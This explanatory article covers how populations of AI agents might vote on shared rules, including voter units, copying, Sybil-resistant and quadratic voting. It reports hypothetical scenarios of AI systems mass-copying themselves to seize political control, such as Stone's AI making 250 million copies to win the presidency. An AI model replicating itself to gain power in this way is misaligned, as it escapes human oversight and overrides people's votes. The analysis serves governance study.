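# Voting and Collective Rule-Making by Populations of AI Agents

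## What it means for AI agents to vote on shared rules

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks over many steps. It can search the web, run code, spend money and exchange messages with other agents. When many agents work in the same place, they need rules, such as who may use a shared machine and when, or what happens to an agent that breaks an agreement. Usually a person or a company writes those rules, but the agents can also decide them by vote, either in their own name or on behalf of the people they work for.

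Most of the ideas behind such schemes are older than AI. The voting rules come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many preferences into one decision. The idea of rules that govern how other rules change comes from constitutional law. Computer security researchers have long experience with people who open many accounts to vote more than once. The new element is voters that can be copied quickly. A human electorate grows slowly and has one body per member, but anyone with enough computing power can start more agents from the same model on the morning of a vote and shut them down after the count.

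### Agents, instances, copies and principals

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Such an agent consists of a trained model, called the base model, and the software around it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists the main parts of that software: a profile that sets the agent's role, a memory, a means of planning, and tools for carrying out the plan. Two agents can share a base model and still behave differently if, for example, one has instructions to buy cheaply and the other to finish by Friday.

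An instance is one running agent. Chan and colleagues liken it to a process in an operating system. A computer can run several copies of a program at once, each with different files open, and a company can likewise run thousands of instances of one model, each with its own history, memory and tools. Software separates the instances, since a single chip may process several of them in one batch.

A copy is an instance that starts from the same model and state as another. How alike the two are depends on what the operator carries over. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal study of how to tell agents apart, lists three options: the model's weights alone (the numbers that training produced), the weights with the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Only the last produces a copy that starts exactly where the original is, and even then the two diverge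 as they receive different messages. A copy that has diverged through different memories, instructions or training is a fork. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every copy or fork its own identifier, with a record of its parent. This makes sense for tracing which agent did what, but it doesn't follow that every agent with an identifier should have a vote.

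Philosophers disagree about where one agent stops and the next begins. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares two views. On the first, a language model's mind begins and ends with an instance of activity. On the second, the mind belongs to the model together with a persona, a stable character that the model takes on in many instances at once, so a hundred instances could be one mind. Anyone drawing up a list of voters will look for a unit that is easier to check, and the obvious candidate is the principal.

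A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from law. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American legal doctrine, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. AI companies have adopted the term, though it fits AI agents only loosely because they are not legal persons. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They distinguish principals from people whose interests count but who give no instructions, such as a third party in a conversation. The same distinction arises in any vote by agents, since a rule can affect people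 whom no agent represents.

### Four principals and ten agents

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana own a cluster of machines together, and their agents bid for hours on it in a shared market. Ana runs six copies of her agent, Ben runs two, and Chen and Dana run one each. Morning hours are in high demand, so Chen's agent proposes capping each principal at 30 percent of them. Each principal's share of the vote depends on whether the market counts votes by agent, by principal or in some other way.

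| Principal | Agents | Share with one vote per instance | Share with one vote per principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 60% | 25% |
| Ben | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| Chen | 1 | 10% | 25% |
| Dana | 1 | 10% | 25% |

With one vote per instance, Ana alone can defeat the cap and pass any rule that needs a simple majority. With one vote per principal, she has to win over two of the other three principals. Counting by instance also lets vote shares shift without anyone changing their mind. If Ben starts five more copies overnight, he holds seven of fifteen votes, and Ana's share falls from 60 percent to 40 percent.

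### One decision from start to finish

A voting procedure must first define who can vote. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for an economy of agents with different owners, gives one vote to each "producer" agent, which does the work, regardless of its reputation or wealth. "Clerk" agents, which run the procedure, have no vote. Every producer must be traceable to a human principal and put down a deposit, which makes it expensive to add extra voters, but the votes still belong to agents rather than their owners.

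Voting systems also differ in who may propose a rule. *Internal vs. External* (2026), which compares ways to arrive at rules for groups of agents, lets each agent propose up to two amendments per round. Ruan and Zhang ask for at least five sponsors per proposal, to keep out nuisance proposals. That is a low bar in the populations of 50 to 1,000 that they have in mind. In the market for computing time, Ana's agents could sponsor whatever they liked, but Ben, Chen and Dana have only four agents between them and could bring nothing to a vote unless one of hers joined them.

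The proposal then needs a form that other agents can read. In *Internal vs. External*, an agent states whether it wants to add, modify or repeal a rule, which existing rule it means, and a name for the new one. It also supplies the exact text that agents will later read, a one-line summary, a priority level and why the change would help. Voters answer yea, nay or abstain, with a brief justification. Ruan and Zhang include more steps before the vote: a clerk publishes performance data, the agents take a straw poll, and they then hold up to three rounds of discussion, speaking in random order.

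Yes-or-no ballots suit a single proposal. When there are several options, the result can depend on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns ballots into one outcome. In plurality voting each voter names a favorite, while in approval voting each voter marks every acceptable option. Ruan and Zhang have agents rank all the options and then apply Copeland's method, which compares the options two at a time and picks the one that wins the most comparisons. Ties go to the option whose worst defeat was the narrowest.

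Say the market is choosing between the cap, an auction and a first-come queue, and every agent ranks the options as its principal would:

- Ana: auction, queue, cap
- Ben: queue, cap, auction
- Chen: cap, queue, auction
- Dana: queue, auction, cap

With one vote per principal, the queue wins, beating both the auction and the cap by three to one. With one vote per instance, the auction wins, beating the queue by six to four and the cap by seven to three. Both counts use the same rankings and the same method.

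A voting threshold must specify both how much support is enough and what total that support is measured against. In the game that *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) describes, play stops when 66 percent of all agents vote to stop. With ten agents, that takes seven votes, and an agent that stays silent has the same effect as one that votes against. If the rule required 66 percent of the votes cast and only five agents voted, four votes would be enough. Many procedures therefore add a quorum, a minimum turnout without which the vote is void. Ruan and Zhang set theirs at 60 percent of voters. Ana's six agents make up exactly 60 percent of the market, so under that quorum they could hold a valid vote on their own or void any vote by boycotting it. Whether high thresholds and quorums protect minorities such as Chen and Dana depends on who was put on the voter roll beforehand.

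Finally, the result has to take effect, either as text or as code. As text, the winning wording goes into the instructions that every agent reads before it acts, and the rule works to the extent that agents understand and follow it. Even training on a text, which should shape behavior more strongly than a paragraph in the instructions, may not ensure compliance. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training and still warns that Claude's behavior may not always match it.

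AgentCity removes that step by turning the outcome into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs as written. Four automatic tests first check that the approved proposal stays within budget, that agents have the abilities it calls for, that it keeps those who make rules separate from those who carry them out, and that its parts depend on each other consistently. A clerk then enters the approved values into a template, and a final check compares the contract with the proposal item by item and rejects any mismatch. Ruan and Zhang write that this makes unconstitutional legislation "impossible, not merely punishable". That holds for violations the four tests can detect, but a rule can pass all of them and still be unfair to Dana.

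The cap on morning hours could be written as code or as text. As code, the scheduling program would refuse Ana's next booking once she reaches 30 percent. A text rule might make an exception for urgent work, which the four people probably want, but Ana's agents would then decide what counts as urgent.

### Proxies, and rules about rules

An agent that votes in its own name casts a ballot that carries its own view, however much its instructions have colored that view. A proxy casts its principal's vote. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give the second case a precise form. Write θᵢ for the preferences of participant *i* over the possible outcomes. A social choice function *h* assigns an outcome ω to every full list of preferences:

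h(θ₁, …, θₙ) = ω

Real procedures have no access to the θᵢ. They work with what the participants write and mark, and a proxy supplies those marks in a person's place. On this account, the proxy represents the person well if using it doesn't change the expected payoffs from the final outcome, even if it chooses different words along the way.

Agency law requires more than equal outcomes. Under the *Restatement*, an agent must act loyally and follow lawful instructions, and the principal can normally withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Votes in a company usually attach to shares, so a shareholder who names six proxies gets no extra votes. An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. If Ana's proxy started a seventh copy and gave it a ballot, a lawyer would ask whether Ana had allowed that. The market could prohibit it even if she had.

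Such a rule, for example "one vote per instance" or "seven votes of ten pass a proposal", would govern how agents make rules, whereas the cap governs how they use the machines. *Laws, Norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* makes this distinction using a scheme that the political economist Elinor Ostrom developed for studying how groups govern themselves. At the constitutional level people set the meta-rules, and at the policy-making level they enact laws and regulations that comply with them.

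AgentCity has the same layering in software. Foundational contracts set the economy's purpose and hard limits, meta-contracts set the procedures, and operational contracts define the work to be done. Humans write the first two layers, and in the current design agents cannot alter either. This severely restricts self-government, but the market example shows why a designer might want it. Suppose Dana proposes a move to one vote per principal. Under the existing rules, ten instances would vote on her proposal, and Ana has six of them. Unless a separate amendment rule covers such changes, Ana could use the current counting method to keep it in place.

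### Judgments and interests

A vote can report a judgment or express an interest, and the same ballot can involve both. Whether a 30 percent cap will shorten the morning wait has an answer that doesn't depend on what voters want, so a vote on it reports a judgment. Chen and Ana may disagree about whether short waits should matter more than cheap hours without either being mistaken, because each vote expresses an interest. The vote to stop in *Can AI Agents Agree?* is clearly a judgment, since the agents report whether they believe that everyone is now proposing the same value, and they can be wrong.

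In judgment votes, more voters help because their errors cancel out. If three voters are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 78 percent of the time. Three copies that always make the same mistakes are still right only 70 percent of the time. AI voters are especially prone to this problem because agents built on the same base model tend to share its blind spots. Ana's six agents may still know more about waiting times than Dana's single agent if they have bid at different hours, since each has seen a different part of the queue.

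Interest votes work differently. Even if Ben and Dana ranked every option the same way for years, each would still have a claim to a vote, because both have to live with the result. Agreement between voters is a reason to discount their ballots when the question is what will work, but not when it is whose wishes should prevail. In an interest vote, what matters is the number of people with a stake, and adding copies of Ana's agent does not change that number.

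This assumes that the agents have no stake in the outcome. Askell and Carlsmith leave open whether Claude has some kind of moral status, and if agents did have interests that deserved weight, six instances might have six sets of them. Without such interests, an agent voting on a question of interest can only be a proxy for someone else, even if the rules don't call it one.

Most real proposals involve both forecasts and preferences. When Chen's agent votes yea on the cap, its vote combines a forecast about waiting times with a guess about how much Chen minds waiting. A market could collect these separately, with one line on the ballot for the expected wait under each option and another for the principal's ranking of the results. It could then combine the forecasts in a way that allows for shared errors, and count each principal's ranking only once.

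## Who should get a vote when agents can be copied

Counting each principal's ranking once works as long as agents only pass on other people's wishes. If agents have their own votes, someone must decide what counts as one voter, a question human electorates rarely face. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out that "one person, one vote" assumes separate persons who are easy to count. An AI agent might split into any number of duplicates, merge them again or return to a saved version of itself, and the two philosophers doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons that would be.

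### Five possible units

A vote could go to each running instance, to each persistent identity with its own memory, to each base model or to each principal. Voting weight could also depend on the stake or computing power that a participant commits. These options give different results when an operator copies an agent an hour before the vote, when a fork has developed separately for a year, when an instance is paused on election day, and when two copies merge into one.

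| Unit | Copy made an hour before | Fork after a year apart | Instance on pause | Two copies merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Gains a vote | Has its own vote | Has no vote | Two votes become one |
| Persistent identity | Depends how much separate history the rules require | Has its own vote | Keeps its vote | Two votes become one, if each copy had one |
| Base model | Gains nothing | Gains nothing unless it has new weights | No effect | No effect |
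| Principal | Gains nothing | Gains nothing | No effect if the principal can vote another way | No effect if both copies have the same principal |
| Stake or computing power | Gains nothing without new resources | Has whatever it commits | Keeps votes from stake, loses votes from computing | The two shares add up |

Instances are the easiest unit to count, because a server log shows which ones are running. They are also the easiest to abuse. Whoever runs the machines could add copies for the day of the vote, or pause an opponent's agents and restart them after the count.

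A persistent identity is a record of memories, commitments and dealings with others that survives a restart. This is closer to what people usually mean by a voter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a person's capacities show over a whole life, which makes it doubtful that an instance lasting a few minutes qualifies. But a copy made an hour ago has all the original's memories, so both can claim to be the agent that was on the voter roll yesterday.

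The rules could require a copy to have some separate history before it counts as a new voter, but it is unclear how to measure that history. In the draft paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines two duplicates who split twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives since. He wonders whether the death of one would matter as much as an ordinary human death. Such duplicates would count as two voters if the rules measured time apart, but as hardly more than one if they measured difference. An operator could also easily cheat a test of difference by giving each copy different documents to read overnight.

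If each base model gets one vote, copying an agent doesn't add votes, but agents with opposed interests can be forced to share one. If Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana all rented the same model, their ten agents would have one vote between them. Operators would also have a reason to retrain a model slightly and register the result as new.

Technical units are a poor way to count agents because they don't track agents' goals. As Arbel and colleagues note, a cluster of instances may share one set of goals or pursue several that conflict. For legal liability, they propose companies that humans own and AI agents run. The agents running a company would have reason to share control of its money and computing power only with agents that have the same goals, so the company would tend to behave like a single agent however many copies worked inside it.

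*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns, though, that giving votes to legal entities such as corporations would give whoever controls them several votes. The same problem arises if companies count as principals. Ana could set up five companies as easily as five agents, so a register of principals has to trace each company back to the people behind it.

If votes are weighted by stake or computing power, an agent gains nothing by copying itself, since a hundred copies have to share what one agent had. Schwitzgebel asks whether an AI person who runs at a tenth of human speed, and so has a tenth of the experiences in a year, should get a tenth of a vote. Weighting by computing power would give that person roughly a tenth of a vote, and would give ten votes to someone who runs ten times as fast. But speed costs money. Under one vote per instance, the richest operator can win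 by buying machines to run copies on, and weighting by computing power lets that operator win without making the copies.

### An agent's own vote and its principal's

An agent acting as a proxy only casts its principal's vote, so denying extra votes to its copies does not wrong them. But if an agent votes in its own right, its copy has at least some claim to a vote too.

A badly designed system can blur the difference between a vote an agent casts for its owner and a vote it holds in its own right. Suppose a market gave Ana one vote and her agent another, and Ana could tell the agent how to vote. She would then have two votes. For the second to be the agent's own, Ana would have to give up the power to rewrite its instructions before the ballot, which few owners would accept. The rest of this section covers votes that agents hold in their own right, because copying then raises a moral problem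 as well as a practical one.

### Why cheap copies threaten equal votes

The best-known version of the problem comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They write about machine minds with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to reason and make their own decisions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some digital minds will have the same moral status as humans, and beings with equal status are entitled to equal votes.
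2. A copy has the same status as its original.
3. Copies are cheap and quick to make.
4. Digital minds that copy themselves freely will therefore become a huge majority, with a democratic claim to political control.

The claim about copies rests on two principles against discrimination. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, their status shouldn't depend on what material they run on or how they came into existence. A duplicate made this morning has the same status as a being that developed over years. Because software is easy to copy, its population could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as a human population would in centuries. The resulting majority would be entitled to decide on taxes, welfare payments and property rights.

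Humans would be in the minority even if the digital minds split into a dozen parties. But for one person or company to win by copying, the copies must also vote alike. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) address this case in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims. Once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they write, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation."

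### Whether agents have a claim to vote

One reply is that AI agents have no claim to a vote. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that nobody can build an artifact that is a human's peer, so giving any artifact legal personhood would break both justice and democracy. She is especially concerned about artifacts that people can manufacture and quickly replicate. That is a good reason to be careful with votes, but it shows only that voting agents would cause trouble, which could be true even if they had a just claim to vote.

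Political theorists call the question of who is entitled to take part in which democratic decisions the boundary problem. The preface to *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022) describes two common answers, which are to include everyone affected by a decision or everyone subject to it. In the same collection, the political scientists Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg apply both to AI. On the loosest reading of "affected", an AI system already qualifies because it pursues goals and is affected by laws on its use, but a virus would qualify too. They therefore argue that an interest should count only if it belongs to something sentient or conscious.

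Being subject to the law is also an unreliable test, because legislatures and courts can make almost anything a legal person, and some have done so with rivers. A stricter version would require an agent to be able to comply with the law and recognize its authority as legitimate, which takes moral judgment. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think it is far from clear that AI will ever meet such conditions.

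Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use a different test, from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls counted people as full members of society if they had a sense of justice and could form an idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could have both capacities without being conscious. They think no current system has both, and that developers would probably have to build them in deliberately. They would consider a system with both capacities a person with valid claims on society, but they leave open how many votes it should get.

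Today's agents fail all of these stricter tests, so the owners of the computing market can give votes to principals without wronging anyone. This reply weakens as agents come to resemble people. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Laws and economic rules shape her life, but she can't vote or own property. She may not even develop political views, because her maker wants a product that won't anger any of its users. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether excluding such minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

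Some writers would give digital minds other rights before the vote. The forum essay *personhood for digital minds is good* supports letting them trade and be sued, as corporations can, but not letting them vote yet, because no tools exist to stop copied minds from flooding an election. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for rights to own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Under either proposal, a digital mind could sign a lease but would have no vote on the laws it lives under.

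### Sharing or inheriting one vote

Another reply accepts that copies have equal status but denies that each must have a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would accept if humans had the same abilities. If people could produce exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". The creator might have to share voting power with the copies. If a voter with weight *w* makes *k* copies, each of the *k* + 1 resulting voters gets

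w / (k + 1)

and the total remains *w*. An agent with one vote that makes 99 copies ends up with a hundred ballots worth a hundredth each.

Alternatively, the copies could inherit one undivided vote and decide together how to cast it. This can give a different result from dividing the vote equally when the copies disagree. If sixty of the hundred favor a proposal and the rest oppose it, dividing the vote gives 0.6 votes for it and 0.4 against. If the copies instead decide by majority, the proposal gets one full vote.

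Bostrom and Shulman defend such unequal treatment. They argue that two beings can have the same moral status and still differ in ways that justify different rules, and that limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies would reduce the incentive to make them. This is convincing for a copy made an hour before the vote, but much less convincing for a fork with a long life of its own. After ten rounds of doubling, each descendant has 1/1,024 of a vote, however different it has become from the rest. Its share could grow back toward a full vote over time, but then agents could again gain voting power by copying themselves, just more slowly.

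Making copies share one vote would also give people a reason to copy their opponents. A thief who made 999 copies of a stolen agent would cut the original's vote to a thousandth, unless the rules ignored copies made without consent. Operators would also try to pass off copies as new agents. They may be hard to catch because, as Schwitzgebel points out, there is a continuum between exact duplication and creating someone new. For example, prospective parents might pick a half-grown AI from a library and change it a little or a lot.

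The number of copies can matter for more than voting. Schwitzgebel also imagines someone making a million duplicates the day before a census. Where legislative seats are allocated by population, those duplicates could gain their district more seats even if they shared a single vote.

### Closing the roll and limiting copies

A community could also give each new agent one vote when it first joins the roll, and give none to later copies of it. A milder rule would close the roll whenever someone files a proposal, which would exclude a copy made an hour before the vote. If the roll never reopened, the founding agents would become a ruling class. When one of them shut down, its vote would have to lapse or pass to a successor, and if votes passed to successors, someone could accumulate them like property.

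Waiting periods delay newcomers' votes but don't prevent them. Schwitzgebel finds eighteen years excessive for AI systems that are mature from the start. He thinks a wait of seven years, typical for immigrants seeking citizenship, could still bring political chaos after a few elections. Stone, in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, illustrates why even a long wait might not help much. In his example, an ambitious AI makes 250 million copies, waits eighteen years for them to reach voting age, and wins the US presidency even if every human votes against it. The copies have diverged somewhat by then but still have similar personalities. Stone admits that the case is extreme and that rival AIs might copy themselves to oppose the candidate, but humans would be an irrelevant minority even then.

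A waiting period can also exclude the wrong agents. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make operators erase old digital minds and replace them often. Many would be erased before they could vote, while an owner with a political plan could keep copies running until they qualified.

The remaining option is to limit copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to put down a bond for each child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. The limit would have to be tight, because even one duplication per AI person per year could, by Schwitzgebel's calculation, multiply the AI population a thousandfold in a decade. If there were one AI person for every thousand humans at the start, AI persons would then be in the majority. As one remedy, he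 considers giving AI systems humanlike costs and delays in reproduction, though they might find that needlessly restrictive. His *Debatable AI Persons* discusses a package of "patchy" rights, which might include full freedom of speech but no right to reproduce.

An older argument against one vote per instance comes from internet forums. If every copy is a new voter, the state can't let people copy freely, even though copying is what makes such minds so useful. The likely result is a large class of unlicensed copies without rights, or an illegal underground that the state has to suppress. To enforce the limits, the state would have to control what software people run on their own machines. Bostrom and Shulman accept much of that control. They say that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run digital minds, including private computers, and suggest AI inspectors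 that forget everything they saw except evidence of a crime. The problem is smaller in a shared computing market, where the scheduler already tracks every process.

Someone must also decide who gets the permits, and existing voters have a stake in that decision. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing in Bowman's collection, recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were reluctant to extend it because new voters would dilute their power. An electorate that controls the supply of new voters could likewise set the quota to protect its own power while presenting it as a safeguard.

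### Changing one person, one vote

The remaining reply is to give up the rule that every person has one equal vote. A community might choose a voting rule under which no one gains from having extra identities, or give less weight to the ballots of voters who are too similar. It could also change its institutions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or live as two peoples under something like international law.

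A legislature with two chambers would fall in between. Bills would need a majority in both a human chamber and an agents' chamber, so copying could never produce enough votes to override the humans. But copying could still decide who controlled the agents' chamber, and whoever controlled it could veto any bill, so the agents would need a rule about copies for their own elections.

If agents have equal status, a guaranteed share of power for humans also needs a justification. Shulman and Bostrom consider several. Humans might claim the share because they are more powerful, but then they would lose it once the balance of power changed. They might say that people owe more to their own communities than to strangers, but an AI that works as someone's assistant may be closer to that person than a human on the other side of the world.

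Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise that preserves some human property and privileges could still be defensible. They suggest that creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the compromise could keep it stable. They recognize that designing minds to consent may be objectionable, much as many people would object to engineering a child's genes to instill particular loyalties. The plan would also depend on mass-producing voters who reliably support a cause, which is the danger it is meant to prevent.

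## Voting rules that give nothing to extra identities

A community can look for a voting rule under which extra identities give a voter no advantage, instead of limiting copies or making them share a vote. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, call voting under several identities false-name manipulation. Computer security researchers call it a Sybil attack, and call each fake or duplicate identity a Sybil.

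### What false-name-proofness requires

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. It is false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra ballots under other identities. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof but not false-name-proof. If one voter prefers A and two prefer B, the A supporter gains nothing by voting for B, but can win three to two by using two fake identities to cast extra votes for A.

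Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, define the property formally. Write f(P) for the outcome when the voters cast the ballots P, and suppose that voter *i* has voted sincerely. The rule is false-name-proof if, for every set Q of extra ballots,

f(P) ≽ᵢ f(P + Q)

where ≽ᵢ means that voter *i* likes the outcome on the left at least as much. They call this the strong version. In their weaker version, Q contains only duplicates of *i*'s own ballot. That describes an agent whose fresh copies all vote as it does, while an operator who can tell each copy how to vote calls for the strong version.

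Rules should also satisfy participation, which means that no voter does better by staying away. If voters are never indifferent between outcomes, participation and even the weak version of false-name-proofness together imply that a hundred identical ballots count exactly as much as one. Suppose a copy of voter *i* joins and casts the same ballot. By false-name-proofness, *i* can't prefer the result with the copy. By participation, the copy can't prefer the result without it. The two have the same preferences, so both results must be the same.

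### Conitzer's theorem and its price

In a choice between A and B, a voting rule that gives nothing to extra identities can respond only to whether each option has any supporters. If both have supporters, a rule that treats the options alike has to flip a coin.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, extends this to any number of options. He allows rules to use chance, and requires them to treat voters alike and options alike. The only such rules that satisfy participation and strong false-name-proofness work like this:

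1. With some fixed probability, pick an option at random and ignore the ballots.
2. Otherwise, draw two options at random. If every ballot prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, flip a fair coin between them.

Even the most responsive of these rules, which always goes to step 2, makes little use of the ballots. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that if 100 voters prefer A and one prefers B, A still wins only half the time. In the computing market, the four principals disagree about every pair of options, so the cap, the auction and the queue would each win with probability one third, even though three of the four principals prefer the queue to each rival. With ten options, even everyone's favorite would win only one time in five, because the draw would usually leave it out.

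A community can avoid the lottery by favoring some outcomes. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe an earlier result by Fioravanti and Massó on votes over several separate items, such as a list of amendments. Under the false-name-proof rules in that result, each item needs either a single vote or unanimous support to pass. One agent can pass an amendment in the first case and block it in the second, so Ana's other five add nothing.

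That result assumes that a voter's opinion of one item doesn't depend on which others pass. Chen might like either a cap or an auction but hate having both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that once voters may have such preferences, no rule that uses only each voter's top choice, treats the items alike and allows every combination to win can be false-name-proof and also satisfy participation.

### When extra identities cost something

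Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give each voter one free vote and assume that every further vote costs *c*, on a scale where getting the preferred option is worth 1. Under their rule for two options, a unanimous choice always wins. If A has *x* votes and B has *y*, with x ≥ y > 0, A wins with probability

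min{1, ½ + c(x − y)}

An extra vote never raises the chance of winning by more than *c*, so it is never worth more than it costs. At *c* = 0.15, an option wins 65 percent of the time with a one-vote lead, 80 percent with a two-vote lead, and always with a lead of four or more. Wagman and Conitzer prove that as the electorate grows, the chance that the majority's choice wins approaches 100 percent, because close results become rare.

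But the cost has to be large relative to the stakes. If an identity costs one cent and the outcome is worth $100 to a voter, *c* is 0.0001 and an option needs a lead of 5,000 votes to guarantee a win. Such low prices are realistic. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. They found that the median cost of faking or ruining an agent's reputation was under six cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the two other blockchains in the study.

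Voters can also share the cost of extra votes. Suppose two A supporters face two B supporters at c = 0.15. If each A supporter buys one extra vote, each pays 0.15, but A's chance of winning rises by 0.30. Copies of one agent would find it especially easy to coordinate like this. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also withstands such groups, but it is much less responsive to voters' preferences. At c = 0.1, in a large electorate where between one third and two thirds prefer A, it picks the minority's option at least 40 percent of the time.

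Another approach is to give newcomers little weight until they have earned trust. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that many agents maintain, does this to limit the influence of each false identity, but it doesn't limit their combined influence. If a newcomer had a hundredth of an established agent's weight, a thousand newcomers would match ten established agents. The paper therefore recommends additional defenses, such as limiting how fast anyone can create identities and charging operators a registration fee.

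### When the share of false identities is limited

A community can also accept that some false identities will get onto the voter roll, and set its threshold accordingly. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, do this for proposals to change the status quo. They want Sybils to be unable to force through a change that the genuine voters reject, which they call safety. They also want the genuine voters to be able to make a change even if every Sybil opposes it, which they call liveness. If a share σ of all voters are Sybils and everyone votes, a proposal should need more than

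½ + σ/2

of the votes. Suppose 20 of 100 voters are Sybils, so that a proposal needs more than 60 votes. If all 20 vote yes, a proposal that passes still has at least 41 supporters among the 80 genuine voters. If all 20 vote no, 61 of the 80 can still pass it. Once Sybils make up a third of the roll, the threshold is two thirds, and even a unanimous genuine electorate can't exceed it. The Sybils can then veto any change.

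This rule only ensures that Sybils can't impose a change without majority support among genuine voters. It isn't false-name-proof, since an extra vote can still tip a close result.

Low turnout makes both goals harder to reach. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, write μ for genuine voters who abstain, as a share of the whole roll. They prove that a rule can guarantee both safety and liveness only if

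3σ + 2μ < 1

With 20 percent Sybils, abstainers must make up less than 20 percent of the roll. If the abstainers are a random sample of the genuine voters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, where σ is the Sybils' share of the roll and μ is the abstainers' share, so abstainers can make up almost 40 percent.

Existing agent populations seem to be far beyond these limits. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If each principal should have one vote, almost 99 percent of those agents are surplus. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of the reviewers on each of the three blockchains they studied as Sybils. In the computing market, six of the ten agents are surplus by the same standard. The threshold would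 be 80 percent, and Ana could block every change.

### Splitting a budget under quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is meant to let people vote more heavily on what they care about without letting them dominate. Each voter has a budget of credits, and *v* votes on one question cost v² credits. The sixth vote alone costs 11 credits, while the first costs one. A voter can avoid the rising price by spreading the same 36 credits over several identities:

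| Identities | Credits per identity | Votes per identity | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 36 | 1 | 1 | 36 |

Under quadratic voting, splitting a budget across *n* identities buys √n times as many votes. A fee for each identity reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. If the fee is one credit, a voter with 36 credits does best by setting up 18 identities. For each identity, one credit pays the fee and one buys a vote, which yields 18 votes in total.

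Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that this happens under a wide range of rules and fees. They study decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens on a blockchain. With a fee of *c* per identity, and ignoring setup costs, someone with *a* tokens can get about

a / (2√c)

votes under a quadratic rule. Twice the tokens therefore buy twice the votes, which is the advantage for the rich that quadratic voting should reduce. When Bennett and colleagues replayed ten recent votes from each of five DAOs under this rule, splitting multiplied an attacker's voting power by between 1,172 and 4,039. In the Uniswap DAO, about $75,000 was enough to capture what they describe as a $300 million vote. The same money in a single wallet would have bought only 1/259 of the votes needed.

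Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, is less worried about fraud and collusion in large populations, because a conspiracy would have to be so big that the authorities would probably notice it. In one of his examples, based on a Californian referendum, a group would need nearly 100 members to hold together, because members of a smaller group would have a reason to defect. This argument is much weaker for copied agents. A hundred copies with one owner and one budget have no separate interests that would lead them to defect, and authorities may be unable to tell that they belong together.

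Even perfect identity checks wouldn't stop separate voters from colluding. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes two voters who each care about a different project and agree to support both. If each has 36 credits and spends 18 on each project, each project gets about 8.5 votes, instead of the 6 it would get if each voter spent everything on their own project.

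### Copied proposals

Agents can duplicate both voters and proposals. Even under the limit of two amendments per agent in *Internal vs. External*, Ana's six agents could file twelve slightly different versions of the auction each round. Whether this helps her depends on the aggregation rule.

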